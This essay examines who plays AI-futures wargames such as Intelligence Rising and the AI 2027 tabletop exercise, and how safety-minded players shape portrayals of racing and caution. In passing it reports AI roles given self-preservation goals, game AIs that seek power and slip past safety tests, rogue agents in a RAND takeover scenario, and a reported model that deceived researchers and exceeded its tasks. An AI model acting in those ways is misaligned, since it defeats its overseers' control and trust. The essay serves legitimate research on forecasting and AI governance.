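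### Which roles suffer most

The leader of a secretive rival state is probably the hardest role to portray. Western players can't rely on being like such a leader, they have little evidence about how the leader makes decisions, and usually nobody in the room can tell them when they are wrong. The shortage of evidence may also affect who appears in the game. Hermann and Hermann chose Conrad partly because of the material he had left, and the designer of a modern game might likewise give a prominent part to an official who makes many speeches instead of a more influential one who says little.

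A named individual is harder to portray than a type of official. Far fewer decisions would be realistic for one particular American president than for American presidents in general. The task is even harder if the crisis has no precedent, because the player has no past decision to copy.

Players can also misrepresent people from their own country, for other reasons. A player portraying a politician from the opposing party has plenty of information but may interpret it uncharitably. The public may be misrepresented because it often has no player, so a single organiser's assumption can determine how millions of people are portrayed.

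Players can probably portray advisers and middle-ranking officials from their own country most reliably. Organisers can find people who have done similar jobs, and a brief can describe much of what the job requires. A legal adviser, for example, has a fairly narrow set of things to say, whoever holds the post.

But players respond to one another, so a poor portrayal of one side also distorts the other. If a team plays China as more conciliatory than it is, even a former president on the American side may make concessions they would never have offered the real China. An organiser who can recruit only a few experts may therefore gain more by adding someone who knows the rival country well to the team playing it than by adding another retired official to the American cabinet.

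## Who plays AI futures games, and how do their views differ from those of the people they portray?

In games about the future of AI, people play presidents, Chinese leaders and the chief executives of AI companies. The players tend to be students, researchers and others already interested in AI, and many of them fear that it could cause a catastrophe. Many come from the AI safety community, whose members seem to think a catastrophe is much more likely than most AI researchers do. It is harder to say how far the players' views differ from those of real presidents and chief executives, because the surveys that compare views on this did not set out to sample people in those jobs.

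### The players of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024 and listed the client for each. In 38 sessions, an existing group had arranged for its own members to play.

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
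| Conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

| Location | Games |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 21 |
| Online only | 8 |
| United States | 7 |
| Belgium | 3 |
| Sweden | 2 |
| France | 1 |
| Singapore | 1 |

Courses and student groups account for 19 of the 43 games, and AI companies for four. The list has no category for governments, so any session for a government body must be among the three marked "other". None of the in-person games took place in China, although two of the four teams usually play Chinese roles.

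All five conferences were part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its causes include global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. One effective altruism group advertised a session of Intelligence Rising in a notice titled *AI Safety Wargame Exercise (Optional Prep Session)*. According to the notice, many in the movement prioritize AI because the consequences could be so large and AI safety gets so little attention by comparison.

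Only five of the 43 games were conference games, but these had 20 to 60 players each, while the others usually had 8 to 12. If the averages were 40 and 10, about 200 of some 580 players, or roughly a third, were in conference games.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also estimated how many players had a professional connection to AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or AI governance. In another 15, more than half were training to join those fields. In 14 more, at least a couple of players were working in those fields or training to join them.

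These figures don't show what share of players were safety-minded, because the category of AI development may include both an engineer who trains models and regards talk of catastrophe as science fiction and a researcher who studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their players clustered around groups interested in AI strategy and AI risks, and that people at effective altruism conferences are generally very aware of those risks. This suggests a high share, but they don't estimate it.

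The players also tended to be younger, better educated and more affluent than most people. Most presidents and chief executives are well educated and affluent too, so the players' youth is the more obvious difference.

The three facilitators were also similar to one another in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they found new facilitators through their professional networks. One of their aims was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which doesn't require representative players. Unrepresentative players are a problem only when someone treats their decisions as evidence of what governments and companies would do.

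### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, which describes how AI might become superhuman within a few years by speeding up its own development. According to its *About Us* page, its staff have developed and run more than 30 iterations of a tabletop exercise on the same theme. A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists.

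The organisation doesn't give the share of players from each group. Thirty sessions of 8 to 14 people would have between 240 and 420 places, and "congressional staffers" could mean three people or sixty. The list also doesn't include the roles people played, so a congressional staffer might have played a senator, the president or China.

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described a session he played in. About a dozen people sat around a conference table, playing roles that included a president and a White House chief of staff. One man played the entire AI safety ecosystem. The organisers had selected people for particular parts, and the players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Adler played the AI, and a roll of the dice gave it values that put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

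Adler was already familiar with these ideas. The AI Futures Project thanks him for reviewing *AI 2027* before publication, and he shares its view that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The other players may have been more sceptical, but he doesn't describe their opinions in his account.

Other groups also run the exercise, and each recruits players from its own circle. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* was open only to confirmed participants, and the organisers recommended *AI 2027* as background reading. For Sentient Futures' *AGIxAnimals wargame*, an adapted version played in Warsaw, the organisers picked players who might influence the direction of the animal movement. They then assigned roles by expertise, so someone who knew about government or AI companies could play that role. Such a player might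 know the job well but care far more about animals than the person who holds it.

Safety-minded players are the right choice for a few roles. The Montréal version included a role for a leading AI company's safety team, and Adler's session had one for the safety community as a whole. A safety researcher in either role is close to playing herself, but the same convictions may make her less representative if she plays the company's chief executive.

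### How interest and word of mouth select players

To play one of these games, a person has to hear about it, want to play, and have half a day free. Safety-minded people are probably more likely to meet each of these conditions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute the clustering of their players to recruitment by word of mouth. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's slides for players, tells them that the organisers invited them for their background in developing or regulating AI. People who want to host the AI Futures Project's exercise fill in a form on its website, which they are unlikely to visit unless the subject already interests them.

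Modest advantages add up quickly because they multiply. The odds that a player is safety-minded are

odds among players = odds in the population × H × C,

where H is how many times likelier safety-minded people are to hear about the game, and C is how many times likelier they are to come once they have heard. Suppose that 5% of the people who could reasonably play are safety-minded, which is odds of 5 to 95. If they are three times as likely to hear about the game and ten times as likely to come, the odds among players are about 1.6 to 1, and 61% of the players are safety-minded. With only the first advantage the share would be 14%, and with only the second it would be 34%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small minority can fill most of a room without anyone intending it. Weighting the players by age or education would do little about this, since the trait that brought them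 to the game is the opinion itself.

A cabinet secretary can spare four hours on a Saturday far less easily than a student can, so the people with the most power are less likely to play. In March 2025, long after all 43 games had ended, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reported that Gruetzemacher would like to bring Intelligence Rising to a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration.

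Some organisers draw their players from a different circle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an AI crisis simulation at a Johns Hopkins symposium on emerging technologies, which presumably attracted people interested in foreign policy, and RAND runs exercises that simulate a committee of the US National Security Council. The AI Futures Project hopes to reach far beyond its own circle, and in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* it sought a developer for an online version that millions of people might eventually play, with language models in the other roles. Many of those players would never have met an AI safety researcher, though they would still have chosen to play a game about AI.

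### How likely do safety-minded people think a catastrophe is?

Neither organisation describes its players' opinions, so the nearest evidence comes from surveys of the communities many of them belong to. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers in February 2026 from people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100".

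The usual comparison for researchers in general is a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was about 5%, according to a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*.

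The fivefold gap between safety leaders' estimates of the danger and the typical researcher's is only a rough comparison. The summit's question covered every cause of extinction, not just AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war. Answers in 2026 may also be higher because AI had advanced so much since 2023. Still, the summit answers barely overlap with the typical researcher's, since the lowest was 5%.

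The summit's median respondent also expected powerful AI soon, giving even odds that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. One commenter on the survey pointed out that selection partly explains this. People who think such systems are a century away have less reason to devote their careers to AI safety, and people who worry mainly about the harm AI does today tend to call themselves AI ethicists and go to other events.

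Another commenter thought the selection was even narrower, complaining that the organisers had invited people who already held a particular set of beliefs, which he guessed represents about 30% of thinking on AI safety. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk would attract people worried about it. Other commenters listed several camps within the field, including one that campaigns for a pause in AI development and another, around Anthropic, that is more favourable to racing. Two safety-minded players could therefore agree that AI might kill everyone and still disagree about whether their team should slow down.

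### Putting the same questions to different groups

When two separate surveys get different answers, the cause may be that they asked different questions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, avoided this problem by asking safety researchers, academics and people in industry to rate the same statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

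| Statement (average rating) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

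The first three rows show large gaps. People in industry leaned towards thinking the risks are overstated, while safety researchers firmly disagreed. But all three groups agreed that technical researchers should think about catastrophic risks, and none thought safety work was a waste of time, so a player who portrays company staff as contemptuous of safety would be exaggerating.

The groups were tiny. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied. Every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements, and the industry averages fit a group of 14. The two-point gap between safety researchers and industry on whether the risks are overstated has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points, so it is very probably real but could be anywhere from about one point to three.

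Most of the safety researchers had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship with which Field was also affiliated. This is a weakness in a survey of the whole profession, but it may make the survey a better guide to the players of AI games, because fellows on a safety programme are much like the trainees who filled more than a third of the Intelligence Rising sessions.

### What most worries AI researchers

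The largest of these surveys gives the lowest figure for concern about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 4,260 researchers contacted in mid-2024. When asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. The 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

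O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey for demanding forecasts and for coming from an organisation focused on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related suspicion that funding linked to effective altruism influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers think existential risk is a concern.

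The two results are compatible. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a near-certainty of more misinformation could honestly answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to O'Donovan and colleagues. The open question records only each person's main worry, so the 3% is not the share of researchers who take extinction seriously.

In a game, however, players' priorities may matter more than the probabilities they assign to outcomes. Each team in Intelligence Rising has only two policy actions per turn. A player who worries most about extinction might use both on a treaty to slow AI development, while one who thinks extinction is possible but puts jobs first might use both on retraining workers.

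Like the games, the surveys depend on who chooses to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, and about 5% finished the questionnaire. Even so, their main result is hard to overturn. If researchers who worry most about existential risk were only half as likely to answer as their colleagues, their true share would be about 6%, and if they were twice as likely, it would be 1.5%. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded to its survey. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to limit self-selection by paying respondents, sending many reminders and obscuring the topic in the invitation, though a game about AI catastrophe could hardly hide its topic.

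### Speed, regulation and the public

People outside the safety community also want AI development to be careful. Field asked when humanity should build AGI, and most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided and about a third preferred rapid development. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of an American AI association in which 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing AGI. They also cite a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts who, like the American public, wanted more regulation. A player who supports regulation is therefore not necessarily bringing the safety community's views into the game.

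In some respects the public is warier than the researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey from 2023. Over a third of the British public saw no way AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, while fewer than 1% of researchers held that view. The comparison is rough, since the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later.

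Safety-minded players may be closer to the public than most AI researchers are on whether AI is good or bad overall, but they probably worry about different things than the public does. The harms that the British public chose most often were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service. In the Montréal version of the exercise, someone plays the press and public. A safety-minded player in that role could easily have crowds marching against superintelligence when actual voters would be angrier about fraud, or about a chatbot that won't let them speak to a human.

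### The missing officials and chief executives

None of these surveys sampled heads of government, ministers or chief executives of leading AI companies. The closest groups are Field's 14 respondents in industry and the 23% of O'Donovan and colleagues' sample who worked in companies or the public sector, and these are mostly researchers and engineers. An engineer's opinion of AI risk is poor evidence of what her company's chief executive thinks and no evidence of what a head of government thinks.

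An ordinary survey of chief executives might not help much. So few people run the leading AI companies that their answers would be almost impossible to keep anonymous, and an executive who knows an answer may leak has reason to give one that suits investors and regulators.

Their public statements have the same weakness, but they show that the gap in beliefs need not be large. Field cites a May 2023 statement, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A safety-minded player who portrays one of them may largely share their stated view of the danger but underestimate the pressure from investors and competitors. The gap also depends on the company. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field.

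Officials' views are harder to determine. Kertzer found that demographic differences explain many of the gaps between elites and the public on foreign policy, so a reasonable guess is that officials think about AI roughly as other people of their age, education and party do. If so, a typical official would be much less concerned about extinction than the typical guest at the Summit on Existential Security. But officials also receive classified briefings and visits from lobbyists, which could make them more or less concerned. That guess is about the best available until someone asks officials and players the same questions.

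### Does expertise make a game more realistic?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least 39 of their games included people with expert knowledge of the subject, and argue that this made the players' actions and the resulting stories more realistic. The argument has some merit, because a novice playing the president may not know that advanced AI depends on huge numbers of specialised chips, and so may never think of restricting their export. Half a day is too short to both teach the subject and play the game.

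But players who know a lot about AI may assume that the officials they portray understand it as well as they do. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The idea is basic to the case for taking AI risk seriously, yet 63% of the AI experts Field surveyed had never heard of it or knew only the name, so a president probably couldn't explain it either. A player who has studied it may act on a faint warning sign that the real president would ignore.

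Defenders of expert players can argue that advisers would explain the danger to a real president in a crisis, so a well-informed player simply starts with that knowledge. This is reasonable as long as the adviser would be present, would be believed, and would share the player's opinion. A real president might hear from a safety researcher and then from an executive who thinks the researcher is overreacting.

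A more serious objection is that players who learned about AI from the same people may share the same mistakes. The AI Futures Project says that around 25 of its exercises, and feedback from more than 100 people, informed *AI 2027*. The version on its website in turn begins partway through that scenario, after an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. This starting point may turn out to be accurate, but players accepting it isn't independent support for it, because people who thought it absurd would have been less likely to attend.

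The organisation does invite criticism. It has offered $100 to anyone who finds an error in its work and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and the reviewers it thanks include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims. This helps to correct the written scenario, but it doesn't ensure that sceptics are among the players when the one portraying the president has to decide whether to shut down a data centre.

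Organisers could recruit experts who agree with each other less. In Field's survey, 43% of AI experts thought that catastrophic risks were overstated, and these people also know how models work. Realism is a reason to recruit people who understand AI, but not to find so many of them through the safety community.

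## How do player pools affect the cooperation, racing and caution seen in AI games?

The published results don't fit well with the idea that an AI game will be too cautious if many of its players fear a catastrophe. A game is too cautious if its presidents and chief executives delay, pause or restrict dangerous AI systems more often than real ones would. In Intelligence Rising, somebody spoke up for safety in almost every game, yet the teams that built the most advanced AI still released it. One possible reason is that safety-minded players believe real executives race, speeding up AI development at the expense of safety work to stay ahead of a rival, and so play them that way.

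### Safety champions and last-minute releases

The most advanced technology in Intelligence Rising is "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team releases such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. Often more than one team releases a system on the final turn. Each team rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, two releases would end well 64% of the time and three only 51% of the time, so a close race is dangerous even when every team is fairly careful.

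In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this could reflect the players' personal biases. The teams' motives could also be cynical, because talking about safety may earn a team "soft power", one of the resources the game tracks. Some teams began championing safety only midway through, so playing the game may have changed their minds.

The company teams spent a fair amount of time convincing both governments that AI safety mattered, but this talk could mean little in practice. Near the end, the companies rushing to build the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. When the facilitator offered a last chance to wait, no team chose to wait for safety reasons.

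Some players did pause earlier, before anyone had built human-level AI. The facilitators found that pausing then often prevented a catastrophe, though they thought it perhaps less realistic than racing. It is easier to stop when no one has the system than for a player to hold back a finished one while a rival prepares its own. The same players could therefore look cautious or reckless, depending on which decision an organiser reported.

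Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were also rare. When the parties reached one, the facilitator could secretly ask each of them whether it would comply or try to cheat, and cheating was harder if they had put more work into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of AI research capacity tried to cheat. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

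Players portrayed China's government as at least as careful as America's, and the companies as less responsible than either. If players had followed only their own inclinations, and the cautious ones had been spread evenly among the teams, governments and companies would have behaved about equally well. The gap suggests that players also acted on beliefs about what governments and companies are like, although the teams' different powers and goals could explain some of the gap.

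The designers also encouraged racing. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster than they thought most likely. They describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. Even a group made up entirely of complete sceptics might have raced under those rules.

The three facilitators filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, so "almost every game" is a recollection, not a count. They noticed that people with technical backgrounds concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. They also noticed that as players arrived knowing more about AI risk over the years, the games focused more on races and the difficulty of coordinating. These observations don't show whether the better-informed players raced more or less than the others.

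### How many advocates does it take?

A safety champion in almost every game sounds like strong evidence that the players were unusual. But a game needs only one champion to count, and one is easy to find in a group of ten. If a share p of the player pool would take up the cause, and organisers pick n players independently, the chance of at least one advocate is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A table of ten has at least one advocate 99.9% of the time if half the pool are advocates, and 40% of the time if only 5% are. For the figure to be 93%, or 40 games out of 43, about 23% of the pool would have to be advocates.

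| Advocates in the pool | At least one among ten players | At least one in a team of three | A majority in a team of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 94% | 58% | 16% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 88% | 50% |

A pool with 25% advocates would produce a champion nearly as reliably as one with 50%, but advocates would control far fewer teams. They would outvote the others on about one in six teams of three, compared with half of them in the 50% pool. Once the share of advocates is moderately high, the number of games with a champion is therefore a poor measure of how safety-minded a pool is, and an even worse measure of who makes the decisions.

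The calculation is only a rough guide because members of a student group or a company tend to resemble one another, so advocates may be concentrated in some games and absent from others. Larger games are also more likely to include an advocate. If only 5% of potential players were advocates, a conference game with 40 players would still include at least one 87% of the time.

The same arithmetic makes players look less trustworthy than they are. If four parties sign a treaty and each has a 20% chance of trying to cheat, at least one will try in 59% of games, even though most players keep their word. The facilitator's secret question may also have led some players to consider cheating when they otherwise would not have.

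### Why a cautious player might race

A safety-minded person who plays a chief executive may want to stop but think the real executive would be too competitive to do so. It is hard to know whether she will follow her own judgement or her belief about the role.

A simple invented model shows how the two might combine. Let a be the chance that the player would pause if the choice were her own, b the chance that she thinks the real executive would pause, and w the weight she puts on her own inclination, from 0 to 1. Then

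P(pause) = w·a + (1 − w)·b.

Take a player who would almost certainly pause herself (a = 0.9), who thinks executives almost never do (b = 0.1), and who mostly tries to be faithful to the role (w = 0.3). She pauses with probability

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34,

or 34%. Very different players would pause just as often.

| Invented player | a | b | w | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious, thinks executives race, mostly follows the role | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 34% |
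| Less cautious, thinks executives race, mostly follows her own view | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 34% |
| Fairly cautious, thinks executives sometimes pause, almost entirely follows the role | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 34% |

An organiser who sees a pause in about 34% of games can't tell which kind of player produced that rate. The organiser also can't tell whether the play was too cautious without knowing how often real executives would pause. If they would pause 10% of the time, as the first player believes, her play overstates their caution by 24 percentage points. If they would pause half the time, it understates their caution by 16 points.

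Replacing safety-minded players with sceptics might not produce more racing. A sceptic might pause only 30% of the time herself but think that executives are responsible and would pause 40% of the time. If she also gives her own view a weight of 0.3 and her view of executives 0.7, she would pause in 37% of games, slightly more often than the very cautious player. At these weights, players' beliefs about executives affect the result more than twice as much as what they would do themselves.

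The results of Intelligence Rising are hard to reproduce with this model, because players would have to set their own opinions aside more completely than most people can. Suppose the facilitators offered a last-minute delay in 40 games and the players refused every time. If the chance of accepting were above about 7%, this would be less than 5% likely. To keep her chance of accepting that low, a player who would pause 90% of the time herself would have to give her own view a weight of at most 0.08, even if she thought that executives never pause.

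So the model is probably missing something. Players had victory conditions to meet, and a team of three may talk its most worried member out of waiting. A person's own inclination can also change when a rival is close behind. Someone who would have stopped AI development years earlier might rather release her own system, after some safety work, than let a less careful competitor go first. In that case she races because she herself fears a catastrophe, not because she is trying to imitate an executive.

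### Giving the caution to America or to China

Thomas Kwa has described two games of the AI Futures Project's exercise in which the scenario specified who would be cautious. In one, the American executive was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

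In the second game, China had these qualities, and its government also considered American dominance of AI unacceptable. Almost everyone else, including the AI companies and Europe, acted roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and this time the AIs won easily.

Kwa's explanation is bargaining power. The United States had more of the computing power needed for advanced AI, and more influence abroad. If talks failed, it could carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its own AI. China would do badly without a deal, so it had reason to accept almost any American offer that left it a share of the benefits. When China asked for a pause, it had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and did not fear losing control. China could not even win over an economic partner such as Brazil, which was afraid to oppose the United States.

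If that reasoning is right, the effect of safety-minded players depends on which roles they play. One cautious person playing the American president could change the outcome of a game, while an equally cautious person playing China might change very little. Two games with the same share of safety-minded players could therefore end in opposite ways because the organisers assigned the roles differently. The effect would also depend on the rules. In Intelligence Rising, a careful China sometimes won the race, and its victories often came with much lower safety risks.

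In these two games, the winner changed when the cautious disposition moved from one government to the other, but two games are too few to tell how often that would happen. If every game were a coin toss between humans and AIs, two games would have different winners half the time. Even if humans won 80% of games with a cautious America and only 20% with a cautious China, researchers would need about 13 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

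The cautious government may not have been the only thing that changed. The player controlling the AI draws its goals at random, and some sets of goals are much more dangerous than others. In the China game, the AI sought power within certain ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests failed to catch it. Non-nuclear missiles also destroyed data centres partway through. The game began about nine months before the arrival of superintelligence, which left China little time. Another participant thought China could have pushed for a deal more aggressively from the start.

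Caution in a game can also come from the role rather than the player. The scenario told the players that one government was unusually worried, so they could portray it as cautious without being worried themselves. The games are evidence about what a worried president might achieve, but they don't show whether a worried player would make an ordinary president act like a worried one. The players did, however, think this president was much more worried than a real one would be, which is the sort of belief that would make them race when portraying an ordinary president.

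### What officials chose in RAND's exercises

RAND has run AI exercises with many more people from government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour crisis exercise in which players advise the American president as members of a National Security Council committee. A cyberattack has turned vehicles, drones and other machines against people and killed 26 in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world and seizing factories.

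| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The principals were people such as former deputy secretaries and other senior political appointees. Of the 50 players, 17 had worked in government, a large share for an AI game. But they were not typical officials, because RAND looked for people whose offices dealt with AI policy or national security, or who had shown an interest in AI, and added others whom its experts and earlier invitees recommended.

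The players' views on cooperation depended on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response to deter or forestall further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. All four groups thought a back channel with China, set up in advance, would help in such an emergency.

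This looks far more cooperative than Intelligence Rising, but the players had an easier task. They faced a common enemy, and there was no Chinese team to reject their proposals or cheat on a deal. They also wanted a back channel, which requires much less sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI.

All four groups were cautious about infected systems and wanted to shut them down. They discussed ways of fighting the rogue AI that ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. But some players in every group argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted plans for developing it quickly. The plans and capabilities that Smith and colleagues list do not include a general pause in building more advanced systems.

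The third and fourth runs come close to comparing analysts with officials. Eleven of the 12 players in the third were analysts, most of them junior, and all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials. Both groups played nearly the same scenario, which RAND changed slightly between runs. However, Smith and colleagues combine the results. For example, they report that two groups discussed how the public would react, but not which two. Many of the main concerns came up in all four runs, which is weak evidence that analysts and officials saw the crisis similarly. The groups may also have raised the same concerns because the same kind of briefing and the same set of options guided every discussion.

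RAND's European exercises had more senior players. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards.

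The officials struggled to decide how cautious to be. They spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, and they could not reliably judge the model's risks without trusting its developer. Acting against the developer would also mean admitting a failure of oversight and harming a company the state had paid to build up. Their ideas for protecting vital systems ranged from restricting access to FlowGPT to running simulated attacks. Once a similar model was free to download, restricting FlowGPT would no longer solve the problem.

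Each group of players had a different decision to make, so the exercises can't show that officials prefer practical preparation while safety-minded players worry, negotiate and then race.

| Exercise | Players | Main decision | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly people interested in AI | Whether to release the most advanced AI while rivals catch up | Released it |
| Robot Insurgency | Analysts and officials | How to respond to an attack already under way | Sought shutdowns, counterattacks and a back channel to China |
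| European exercises | Senior officials | How to handle criminal misuse of a state-backed model | Debated thresholds, restrictions and whom to inform |

Only the first exercise made the players choose between safety and winning, so the other two don't show whether senior officials would have waited when faced with that choice. The style of play also differed. RAND asked the Robot Insurgency players for light role-play, which meant representing the interests of a post without imitating anyone who had held it. Their answers are therefore closer to what they would recommend than to a forecast of what a particular administration would do.

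Another RAND scenario suggests that players' opinions about AI itself can favour racing. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had after human-level AI was developed. Those who believed the first country to have it would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

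People who fear advanced AI usually also think it will be extremely powerful, which gives them a reason both to slow its development and to build it first. A sceptic who expects AI to be an ordinary technology has little reason to do either. A pool full of safety-minded players may therefore produce bolder treaties and more desperate races without much changing a game's average level of caution.

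### Did real companies behave as the players expected?

Several decisions by leading AI companies in 2026 gave some idea of how the people portrayed in these games behave. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also stopped training new models for two weeks after some of its models were involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026).

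OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, did not follow at first. Only days earlier, it had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's delay was short, and by early September it had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' report on the launch (2026).

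OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, scrapping its October release after researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond the tasks they gave it, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

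Anthropic slowed down two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued.

At first sight, the companies were more cautious than the players who portrayed them. No team in Intelligence Rising held back a finished system over imminent safety concerns, but OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason. A player who assumed that a chief executive would never delay a model for safety was wrong, at least about executives in 2026.

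But OpenAI and Anthropic gave up much less than a team that waits at the end of Intelligence Rising, since that team may let a rival decide the future of the world. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). Anthropic postponed a training run that had not begun. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

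The game also couldn't have recorded a six-week delay like Anthropic's, which is only about 6% of a two-year turn. A company team could have spent that long on extra testing in every game without anyone mentioning it. Facilitators would notice only if the team decided to give up the release for that turn, which is closer to a two-year pause.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often companies delay releases, because they drew attention for being delays. Gangwar notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, Sol and Luna, in September alone. A fair count would include every model released on time, along with what its tests had found, and would cover companies other than the two that made these announcements.

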